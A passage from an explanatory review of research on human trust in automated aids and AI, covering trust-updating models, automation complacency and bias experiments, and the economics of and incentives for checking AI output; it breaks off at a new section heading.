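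The types did behave differently. Participants had to keep a drifting circle on target on one screen, and could switch to another to check the drones' photographs for themselves. Disbelievers checked on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian group. Disbelievers also scored lower, with 963 points out of 1,500 compared with 1,082, because checking took time away from the tracking task and did not make them significantly better at finding threats.

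Chung and Yang then tried to predict a person's type from a personality questionnaire and were right 70% of the time. Guessing "Bayesian" for everybody would have been right just as often, but it would have missed every disbeliever and oscillator.

### Systems that get better or worse

In the Beta model, the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. Sixty successes and one failure leave the sceptic at 0.88 whether the failure came third or last. An early failure lowers trust more at the time, but later successes raise it to the same level. Experiments in which a system's reliability changes suggest that people give extra weight to either first impressions or recent events, depending on what the experimenters ask them.

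Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had people identify the dominant colour in an image over 300 trials with an automated aid. For one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and trust fell with it. For another group, reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but trust still fell. Trust rose only in a second experiment, where reliability rose from 70% to 100%. The researchers conclude that trust is hard to recover after a poor start, and advise against introducing automation before it is reliable enough. However, participants received no feedback, so those with the improving aid may not have noticed the improvement.

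Two follow-ups used the same kind of task, with reliability changing by 10 points every 50 trials. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, again gave no feedback but measured how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Trust stayed flat in both groups. Switching tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

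People may have relied more on the better aid without learning anything about it. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people who are wrong are often unsure. An aid that is right half the time also disagrees with people when they are right and have good reason to keep their answer.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told 80 people the right answer after every trial. By the end, both groups had seen the aid succeed in 225 of 300 trials, so the Beta model predicts that they should have finished with about the same trust. Instead, those who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust changed detectably as the aid's reliability moved by 50 points. (The statistical test seems to have treated repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different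 people, so the gap between the groups is less certain than it looks.)

A different set of experiments suggests the opposite. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) re-examined data from students who classified ships with an automated aid whose reliability changed without warning. After each classification, the students learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct. The aid's latest success or failure had a large effect on these estimates, which followed the changes in reliability but lagged behind and never fully caught up.

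The wording of the question may explain much of the difference. Answering "What is the probability that the next classification will be correct?" requires a forecast, and people revise forecasts readily. Holland and Neyedli asked people every ten trials whether they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated system", which is more likely to elicit a settled judgement. Somebody could easily lower their forecast after two wrong answers and still consider the system trustworthy.

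The Beta model cannot produce such a strong effect of recent events, because it gives old and new cases equal weight. One alternative that Strickland and colleagues consider is the delta rule, under which the user corrects a fixed share of each surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Under the delta rule with a rate of 0.1, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.95 to 0.855, whether the user has seen 60 successes or 600. Ten more successes bring it back to about 0.95. The two rules therefore imply different versions of the reliability trap. Under the delta rule, experienced users react to an error but soon trust the aid as much as before, while under the other rule they barely react.

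Neither rule can adjust trust for an error the user doesn't notice. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), published online in *Human Factors* in March, examines this problem by varying both people's exposure to a decision support system and how conspicuous its errors were.

### Remembering particular cases

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which the user remembers individual cases rather than keeping a tally. Each memory includes the circumstances, the user's choice and the outcome. In a new case, the user recalls the old ones and averages their outcomes, giving more weight to memories that are recent, often repeated or similar to the present case.

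The strength of a memory fades with the square root of its age, so an experience from 100 minutes ago has a tenth of the strength of one from a minute ago. Repeated experiences add to that strength. The model takes the logarithm of the total, adds random noise and subtracts a penalty for each difference between the old case and the new one. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

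This accounts for the influence of recent events. It also allows trust to vary with the situation (resolution), which a single tally rules out. If an aid has often failed at night, the user's memories of other nights will count most when it gets dark, and the user will trust the aid less.

But this works only if the user has some relevant memories. Suppose all 60 of the cases they remember were routine successes, and a new case differs from every one of them to the same degree. Every memory then receives the same penalty, and the penalties cancel when the model converts the scores into weights. The user therefore trusts the aid as much as they would on a routine case.

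Lebiere and colleagues compared the model with 16 people who had searched aerial images for a target. The participants could take an instant hint from automation that was right 70% of the time, or wait five seconds for a hint from a human commander who was always right. A display showed the age of the automation's data, the number of sensors behind it or both, which helped people predict when the automation would fail. Across four versions of the display, participants rated the automation as 74–82% reliable on average, and the simulated users' estimates averaged 77–81%. The two ranges are close, but the researchers had developed the model on the same data.

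Both the people and the simulated users overestimated the automation's accuracy, probably because they used it selectively. When the display showed both pieces of information, the simulated users chose the automation for 82% of searches, and it was right in 82% of those. Their estimates of 80–81% were accurate for the searches where they used it. When they chose the commander instead, the automation would have been wrong about four times out of five.

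### Estimates that do not move

In both the Beta model and the delta rule, people adjust their estimates after every outcome. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how much people actually adjust them. They had 240 people use one simulated AI assistant for three sets of ten questions, on grammar, travel planning and the content of pictures. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel questions and 90% of picture questions. For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

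To set a benchmark for how far each person's estimate should move, the researchers asked people in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 60%, and expects to move to 68% after a right answer or 48% after a wrong one, gives their first impression the weight of four observations. Bayes' rule then gives how far the estimate should move after each later answer.

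On average, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. They also carried their estimates over between tasks. Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, although its performance on grammar did not predict its performance on pictures. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low functional specificity.

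An average update half as large as the benchmark could mean that everyone makes half-sized updates or that people often make none. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes the same researchers' data and reports that 67.3% of estimates did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as the benchmark. That figure excludes the cases where feedback changed nothing, so it doesn't show that people learn well when they do update. It does show that "people update too little" poorly describes what most individuals did on most trials.

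People may learn something and still give the same answer because they round to the nearest ten, think a small change isn't worth reporting or are tired of the question. But the participants who never changed an estimate within any task had as much reason to change one as everyone else. Their estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy, and its successes and failures differed from their expectations by as much as they did for other participants.

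If some of those estimates really were stuck, a high initial opinion of the system, rather than its good record, would leave those users exposed to its errors. In the original experiment, people let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate. A user who started with a high opinion of a system and never revised that opinion would therefore rely on it heavily from the first day, and continue to after it failed.

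## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

The leading explanation, which Parasuraman and Manzey set out in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is that people have limited attention and shift it to tasks that need it more. Consider a pilot who has to steer, manage fuel and watch the engine gauges. Once a computer monitors the gauges, the pilot rarely finds anything to do when checking them, while the steering still needs constant correction, so the pilot checks the gauges less. This explanation implies that people with no other tasks should keep catching the computer's failures.

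### Gauges, steering and fuel

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people in two experiments on a simple flight simulator (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had already described an experiment with 24 participants, apparently the first of these two (*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1992).

Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. The gauges went wrong a total of 16 times every ten minutes. Usually the automation turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the problem and press a key. The researchers warned everyone that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision, but also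 told them to focus on steering and fuel.

For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed at either 87.5% (14 of 16 faults) or 56% (9 of 16). For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was about 72% in both groups.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, people whose automation kept changing caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation remained low. According to the 1993 paper, the gap began at about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the researchers turned the automation off, so participants had to find every fault themselves. Those who had used constant automation improved but still did worse than the other group.

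When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied, as the attentional explanation predicts.

Another result fits less neatly. People with 56% reliable automation did not catch a significantly larger share of its failures than people with 87.5% reliable automation, although theirs failed seven times in ten minutes instead of twice. With perhaps six people at each constant level, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. People may also have been unable to tell how unreliable the automation was. An unnoticed fault disappeared after ten seconds, so someone who seldom looked at the gauges had little chance to learn how often the automation failed.

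The researchers' explanation is that people made up their minds about the automation too early because its behaviour was constant. They used the psychologist Ellen Langer's term "premature cognitive commitment" to describe a view of a device that someone forms at the first encounter and that each similar encounter reinforces. When the automation's behaviour keeps changing, people have less reason to settle on a view.

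Another awkward result is that people who neglected the gauges did not steer or manage fuel significantly better than those who kept watching. They should have done better if they neglected the gauges because they were busy with those jobs. The scores may have been too coarse to show a small benefit, or people may have made less effort. The experiments therefore show that competing tasks matter, but not that people used the attention they saved on those tasks.

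### A single failure

Aircraft automation is far more reliable than the automation in these experiments. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions by making the automation fail only once. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored the engine, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when monitoring the engine without automation. They were also more likely to catch the failure in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engine caught it equally well in both periods.

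The single wrong alert in the fetal heart-rate experiment may just have been hard to recognise. Comparing early and late failures helps with this problem, and the three-task group became less likely to catch a failure as the session went on. However, the people doing the simple vigilance task also got worse over the half-hour. Watching for rare events for a long time tires people, so part of the three-task group's decline may have been unrelated to the automation's good record.

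Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. Their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with the system, which is harder to blame on tiredness than a decline within one session. It was also worse when the displays were more mentally demanding.

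In this experiment, unlike the 1992 one, the level of reliability mattered. As reliability increased, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels their monitoring was severely impaired.

Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, which appears to cover the same research, adds that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often were worse monitors overall. Reliability could explain this link without trust causing the poor monitoring, because a more reliable system raises trust and also gives people fewer failures to practise on. The evidence that trust causes poor monitoring would be stronger if the link held among people who had used equally reliable systems.

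### Missed problems and bad advice

The flight experiments so far tested only for missed problems (omission errors). In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment that also measured how often people followed wrong instructions (commission errors). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, in which they tracked a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, failed to announce 6, and gave wrong instructions for 6.

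| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 correct (94%) | 71.9 correct (82%) |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 3.92 followed (65%) | – |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the same three error rates (41%, 3% and 65%) in its account of the published paper. One passage in Skitka's report instead says that people with the aid were 65% accurate when the aid stayed silent, but an average of 2.44 misses out of 6 would make them 59% accurate.

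Students without the aid missed only 3% of the silent events but got 18% of ordinary events wrong. The scoring probably explains much of this difference, because Skitka counted any response to a silent event as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button.

The aid helped overall. Students who had it got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of the other 12. An employer who looked only at total accuracy would see a five-point improvement and could easily miss that people were now making errors they had hardly made before.

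On average, these students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. Although they expected it to make mistakes, they followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who believed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them "off-load responsibility", tended to make more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66).

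The report's table appears to show that students who thought the aid had failed on a larger share of events made fewer errors (correlations of −0.28 to −0.44). The report's text states the opposite, that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, which would be surprising. The correlations don't show that doubting the aid protected students, because those who caught more of its failures would naturally report more of them.

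As in the 1992 experiment, paying less attention to the gauges had no obvious benefit elsewhere. Students with the aid did not track the target significantly better, and they reported that the work was just as difficult and took just as much effort.

Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five other indications of a fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down anyway. They said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, so they evidently didn't make the error out of ignorance.

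Adding a second person did not help in another of Skitka's experiments, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 silent events (31%), with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs may have done no better because of social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a job. But the second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so divided attention could explain the result just as well.

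### How not checking feeds on itself

Parasuraman and Manzey combine these influences in one model. It begins with a person's "complacency potential", their readiness to leave a system unwatched. This depends on their attitude to technology and on the system, including how reliable and consistent it is. Circumstances such as a heavy workload or tiredness then affect how much that readiness reduces their attention. The person may look at the raw information less often, or look at it without properly taking it in.

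If a person pays less attention to the automation and it is right, they see nothing go wrong and learn to leave it unwatched more readily. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness". If the automation is wrong, the person may make an omission or commission error. Discovering the error reduces their trust and makes them pay attention again.

The second path should counteract the first, but it works only when people discover errors, and people who check less discover fewer. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 outputs, checking always reveals whether an output is wrong, and users assume every unchecked output is right. Someone who checks every output finds 10 errors. Someone who checks half finds about 5 and concludes that the aid is 95% reliable, while someone who checks one in ten finds about 1 and concludes that it is 99% reliable. The less people check, the more reliable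 the aid looks, which seems to justify checking even less.

A system does not need a good record for people to stop checking it, as long as its failures are easy to overlook. In the 1992 experiment, for example, the green light stayed on when the automation failed, and the fault then disappeared by itself. Tally models of trust do not account for this because they assume that users learn the result every time.

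Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias occur in both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This fits their model, because people who practice with a system that keeps working also learn that it is safe to look away. Expertise may help someone interpret a strange gauge reading, but it doesn't help if they never look at the gauge.

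The individual parts of the model have more support than the loop as a whole. Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring got worse with experience fits the loop, but a direct test would have to track checking, trust and discovered errors in the same people over time. Evidence from newer systems is also thin. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, write that research on automation bias in modern workplaces that use AI "remains limited". A planned experiment, whose design was published in May 2026, would help fill this gap. It would have 200 people detect simulated phishing with an AI's help and test how streaks of correct answers from the AI affect their ability to catch its mistakes.

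### Noticing that a system has got worse

People who see a system's errors may still not conclude that it has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches. Participants first spent at least 60 trials learning how reliable an automated aid was. They then checked each of its outputs for another 100 trials and pressed a "Failure" button if they decided that it had become less reliable. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90%, then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning.

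The researchers estimated how large a drop was needed for a 50% chance of a report. After all 100 trials, the estimate was 4.6 points for the aid that started at 90% and 2.5 points for the one that started at 75%. The difference was also clear after 80 trials, but not after 60 or fewer.

Tan and colleagues suggest that when an aid starts well, people dismiss its early errors as chance. That is plausible, but their results don't show that users of the better aid were worse at telling a real decline from bad luck. The table shows the probability that a typical participant had reported a failure by the end, calculated from the researchers' fitted model.

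| Actual drop in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Users of the 75% aid were quicker to report a small decline, but they also reported one far more often when nothing had changed. A 5-point drop raised the chance of a report by 37 points for them and by 46 points for users of the 90% aid. By that measure, users of the better aid were better at telling a real decline from no change, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one.

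A small decline is easier to notice in a more reliable aid, partly because it increases errors by a larger proportion. When an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, its expected errors per 100 trials rise from 10 to 15, an increase of half. A fall from 75% to 70% raises them from 25 to 30, an increase of a fifth, and chance alone causes larger swings in the number of errors when errors are more common. Given this advantage, users of the 90% aid could have caught more of the small declines by being a little quicker to report, though with more false reports.

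The experiment therefore adds to the attentional explanation but does not test it. Participants knew that the aid might get worse, had a button to report it and checked the aid's outputs as they went. In ordinary work, few people have been told to expect a decline, and those who have stopped checking will not see the extra errors.

### Do missed failures prove complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people can miss a failure without being complacent. Someone with several things to watch can look at each only from time to time. It makes sense to look less often at a source that is rarely wrong, and even someone who does this well will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than they should have.

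In the flight simulator, a gauge fault lasted ten seconds if nobody noticed it. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 12 seconds, and always recognised a fault on sight, would catch 83% of the automation's failures. If the same person glanced every 30 seconds, they would catch only 33%, missing two-thirds of the failures without any lapse of concentration. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how serious a missed fault would be and what else the person needs to do.

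The objection also follows from ordinary definitions of complacency. The manual for NASA's aviation incident reports, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, describes complacency as resting on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". A count of missed failures can't show whether that assumption was unjustified.

Parasuraman and Manzey accept that researchers need a standard for how much checking is enough, and their answer is to measure the checking itself. Some experiments record which readings people look at before they accept an automated diagnosis, and compare them with the readings needed to verify it. Someone who accepts the diagnosis without looking at those readings has failed to verify it, even if the diagnosis is right. This method improves on counting missed failures, but it treats complete verification as the standard. It therefore doesn't fully answer Moray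 and Inagaki's objection that verifying a very reliable system every time may waste effort.

People in the 1992 experiment don't seem to have matched their checking to how often the automation failed. Those with the 56% reliable automation had reason to watch it much more closely than those with the 87.5% version, but they caught no larger a share of its failures, as far as so small a sample can show. The people who checked less also did no better at steering or fuel management than those who kept watching, so it is hard to see what they gained. However, the experimenters had told them to concentrate on those two tasks, and they may have done so without their scores improving.

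The objection is strongest for single failures that come without warning, as in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, because even a sensible person cannot look at everything all the time. It is weaker for the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment, where students had just received a message from the aid that something needed attention, so they knew exactly when and where to look. They could have checked the instruction against a gauge or map on the same screen, which they knew was always right, but they still followed the wrong instruction about two times in three.

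## Is it rational to check less as a system improves?

It can be, if users bear the cost of the errors themselves and know how often the system is wrong. A check saves something only when the system has made an error and the user catches it. It is therefore worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes the user one minute, an uncaught error is as bad as losing 100 minutes, and a check catches 60% of errors. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or about 1.67%.

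| System's error rate | Does checking pay? | Uncaught errors per 10,000 cases | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Yes | 200 | 3.00 |
| 1.7% | Yes | 68 | 1.68 |
| 1.6% | No | 160 | 1.60 |
| 1% | No | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | No | 50 | 0.50 |

When the error rate falls from 1.7% to 1.6%, a rational user stops checking, and uncaught errors rise from 0.68% of cases to 1.6%. The combined loss from errors and checking still falls slightly, from 1.68 to 1.60, because the user no longer checks. Uncaught errors fall again as the system improves further, but they return to 0.68% only when the system's error rate reaches 0.68%.

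As long as users know the error rate and bear all the consequences themselves, a more reliable system can't leave them worse off, even if more errors go uncaught. They could check as much as before and lose less to errors. A rise in uncaught errors after an upgrade is therefore not enough to show that anyone has been careless.

The sudden jump in errors arises because the example treats a check as all or nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, instead lets users choose how many minutes to spend, with each extra minute less likely to turn up an error than the one before. A sensible user keeps looking until another minute would cost more than it is likely to save. That happens when the chance that an error remains has fallen to

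average minutes needed to find an error ÷ (cost of an uncaught error − cost of repairing a caught one)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes ten hours, this threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. The user should spend about 12 minutes checking a draft from a system that is wrong 10% of the time, 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time, and none if it is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. As long as the system's error rate is above the threshold, 0.85% of drafts will still contain an error after checking. A better system therefore saves time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and the user stops checking.

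Which version is more realistic depends on the work. Looking up a date in a source is close to all or nothing, while someone can read a contract more or less closely. Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers rather than people, and they switched abruptly between checking a lot and checking very little.

Both versions also assume that rare errors are as easy to spot as common ones. *Flow-by-Flow*, a 2026 paper on governing AI output, points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of rare targets. In the simple rule, if the chance of catching an error dropped from 60% to 30%, the threshold for checking would double to 3.33%, so a rational user would stop checking sooner. *Flow-by-Flow* also considers the volume of work to review. If AI brings an agency three times as many applications, and the agency becomes half as likely to get each one wrong, it will still approve 50% more harmful applications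 than before.

Users also need evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that a user would need to see 352 drafts in a row pass a thorough audit to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.85%. In the simple example, the user would need about 180 cases in a row to pass if a check finds every error, and about 300 if it finds only 60%. Only cases of the relevant kind count. If one case in 100 is unusual, it takes about 30,000 cases to collect 300 unusual ones.

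### When errors cost more, or cost someone else

The aid in the earlier example is wrong on 1% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, and one case in every 100 is unusual. Its overall error rate is 1.39%, so a user who knows only that figure and thinks every error costs 100 will never check. The table shows the total cost of three policies over 10,000 cases.

| What the user checks | Every uncaught error costs 100 | Uncaught errors cost 1,000 in unusual cases |
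| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 13,900 | 49,900 |
| Everything | 15,560 | 29,960 |
| Unusual cases only | 11,600 | 26,000 |

Checking nothing is better than checking everything if all errors are equally harmful, but much worse if errors in unusual cases are ten times as harmful as others, even though the aid is equally reliable in both situations. Checking only the unusual cases is best in both situations, but the user has to be able to recognise them.

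The rule's result also changes when someone else bears most of the loss. Suppose an uncaught error causes a loss of 100, of which the user bears only 10. The user checks only if the error rate is above 16.7%. At an error rate of 10%, checking would halve the total loss per case from 10 to 5, counting the check itself, but raise the user's own loss from 1 to 1.4. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in software. Reading every change and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve", so shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

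Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task, give it to an AI, or give it to the AI and verify the result. The worker and the employer gain and lose different amounts from success and failure. In the model, the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, except when the two are equally good. Two workers with almost the same ability to spot errors may therefore behave completely differently. AI makes workers who are good at verification more valuable to their employer, but it can make others less valuable, even though they understand the AI perfectly and act in their own interest.

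### Can an employer pay people to keep checking?

An employer who bears the losses could try to pay workers to check. But employers often can't see how carefully someone has checked, so they reward correct answers instead. With such rewards, it costs more to keep people checking the AI as it becomes more reliable, a problem that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox.

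In the earlier example, checking costs the worker 1 and raises the chance of a correct answer by 60% of the AI's error rate. A bonus for each correct answer must therefore be at least 1 ÷ (0.6 × error rate) to make checking worthwhile.

| AI's error rate | Average loss that a check prevents | Bonus needed for each correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6 | 17 |
| 5% | 3 | 33 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 167 |
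| 0.1% | 0.06 | 1,667 |

With an error rate of 5%, checking is clearly worthwhile overall, because it costs 1 and prevents a loss of 3. But the employer has to offer a bonus of 33 and pay it for nearly every answer, since the AI is usually right whether or not anyone checks. Fining workers for errors would be cheaper if the fines could be large enough, but models of this kind usually assume that pay can't fall below zero. (The employer may be able to turn part of an existing wage into the bonus, so the 33 need not all be extra pay.)

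According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, employers in this position may limit their use of AI, let it work unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

More sophisticated bonuses don't remove the problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their proof covers spot checks, rewards for high overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other workers. All of these schemes use workers' results to distinguish those who check from those who don't, and those results become almost identical when the AI is rarely wrong.

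With a simple bonus for each correct answer, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1 ÷ error rate, as in the table. The proven minimum for accuracy-based schemes in general is much lower. If workers value each extra pound equally, this minimum grows with the logarithm of 1 ÷ error rate, so each tenfold cut in the AI's error rate adds the same amount to it.

The theorem is about the cost of keeping effort at a fixed level, but that effort may no longer be worth paying for as the system improves. When the error rate is 0.1%, a check that costs 1 prevents an average loss of only 0.06, so the employer should accept people no longer checking. The paradox matters more when the error rate is 5% or 10%, because a check is still worth more than the effort it takes but less than the bonus needed to motivate it.

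Yin and colleagues' remedy is for the employer to plant AI errors in a small, random share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. Suppose 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 33. A worker who checks every task and catches 60% of the planted errors earns an average of about 1 per task, which covers the effort. The employer pays only that much per task, however reliable the AI is, because workers no longer get a bonus for just passing on its correct answers.

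The employer must know the right answers to these tasks and make the planted errors look like real ones. Reusing the AI's past mistakes largely solves the problem of realism, but it gives people no practice at catching kinds of error that nobody has found before. Yin and colleagues also haven't tried the scheme on people. Their simulations used real survey and protein data but assumed how workers would respond to pay. In those simulations, their full method, which also chose which items to send to workers, cost 70–80% less than other methods for the same statistical precision.

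Using an AI with predictable weaknesses also reduces the bonus needed to get workers to check its output. If workers can recognise the cases in which the AI is wrong 40% of the time, a bonus of about 4 is enough to get them to check those cases, but if they know only that it is wrong 1.39% of the time overall, the bonus has to be about 120. Cachon describes "knowing when to let AI take the task, and when to step in" as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing the AI's work in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

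Employers may also stop asking for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models what happens when AI makes satisfactory work much easier but excellent work only a little easier. This widens the effort gap between the two, so employers have to pay more to get excellent work. Some then offer low-paid jobs that require little effort, even though careful work would create more value. Workers lose the higher pay, and profits can fall too.

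### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, looked at people who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Someone who wants the best return for their effort will accept the AI's answer when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

Suppose someone is right 80% of the time, the effort of working out an answer is equivalent to losing 1 point, and the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10 points. They should accept answers from any AI that is right at least 70% of the time, even if they would be right more often on their own.

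Holstein and colleagues consider this a misalignment that produces over-reliance. That is true if the organisation has more at stake than the person. But if nothing is at stake beyond the 10, accepting the 70% accurate AI is not a mistake, because the extra accuracy would be worth 1, the same as the effort needed to get it.

Their solution is a bonus for people who work out the right answer themselves. They tested it on 180 Americans, each of whom had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. The baseline group earned 6p for each correct answer, however they reached it. The fixed-bonus group earned 3p, plus another 3p if they solved the image themselves. The targeted-bonus group also earned 3p, plus another 6p if they solved the image themselves and the AI had low confidence in its answer.

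| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers accepted without trying to solve the image | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus also improved decisions, but the evidence is weak. Overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 people are far too small to establish a gain of that size. They report the gain as highly significant, but their weighted test seems to treat the data as a much larger sample. The gain was larger on images where people usually beat the AI, but still small for groups of this size.

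People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group. They made fewer mistakes but completed fewer images, so whether the bonus helped depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with an unfinished image.

Some people chose to "solve" an image and then gave the AI's answer. This happened in 45% of responses in the fixed-bonus group and 17% in the baseline group. Some of these people had probably reached the same answer honestly, but others admitted they had done it for the money.

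### Overestimating the system

In the examples so far, a rational user never loses when the system improves, but a user who overestimates the system can. Suppose users believe the system is wrong half as often as it is. They stop checking when its true error rate falls below 3.33%, instead of 1.67%. If the rate improves from 3.4% to 3.2%, they stop checking, and their average cost per case rises from 2.36 to 3.20.

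Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar effect in a model of workers who divide their limited time between projects. Putting more effort into a project makes it more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If workers judge the AI's capability accurately, a more capable AI always increases their total performance. If they overestimate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI lowers total performance. If they underestimate it, performance still improves with the AI, but more slowly.

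Even when workers judge the AI accurately, they may take on more projects, and put less effort into each, than is best for the firm, because their employer pays for the AI on every project. Qi and Wang consider charging workers part of the AI's cost and correcting their beliefs about what it can do. Correcting beliefs is most useful when workers overestimate the AI. When they underestimate it, the correction can reduce profits, because their extra care was making up for taking on too many projects.

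Lijo's model also suggests that overestimating a system's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. Using the figures from the earlier example, and a system that is wrong on more than 8.5% of drafts, someone who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does loses about 33 minutes per draft once the extra errors are counted. Someone who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only 7. Yet the person who overestimates the system appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, so an employer who measures only speed would reward overestimating it.

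These models show what would happen if people overestimated an AI. They don't show how often people do so, or by how much.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

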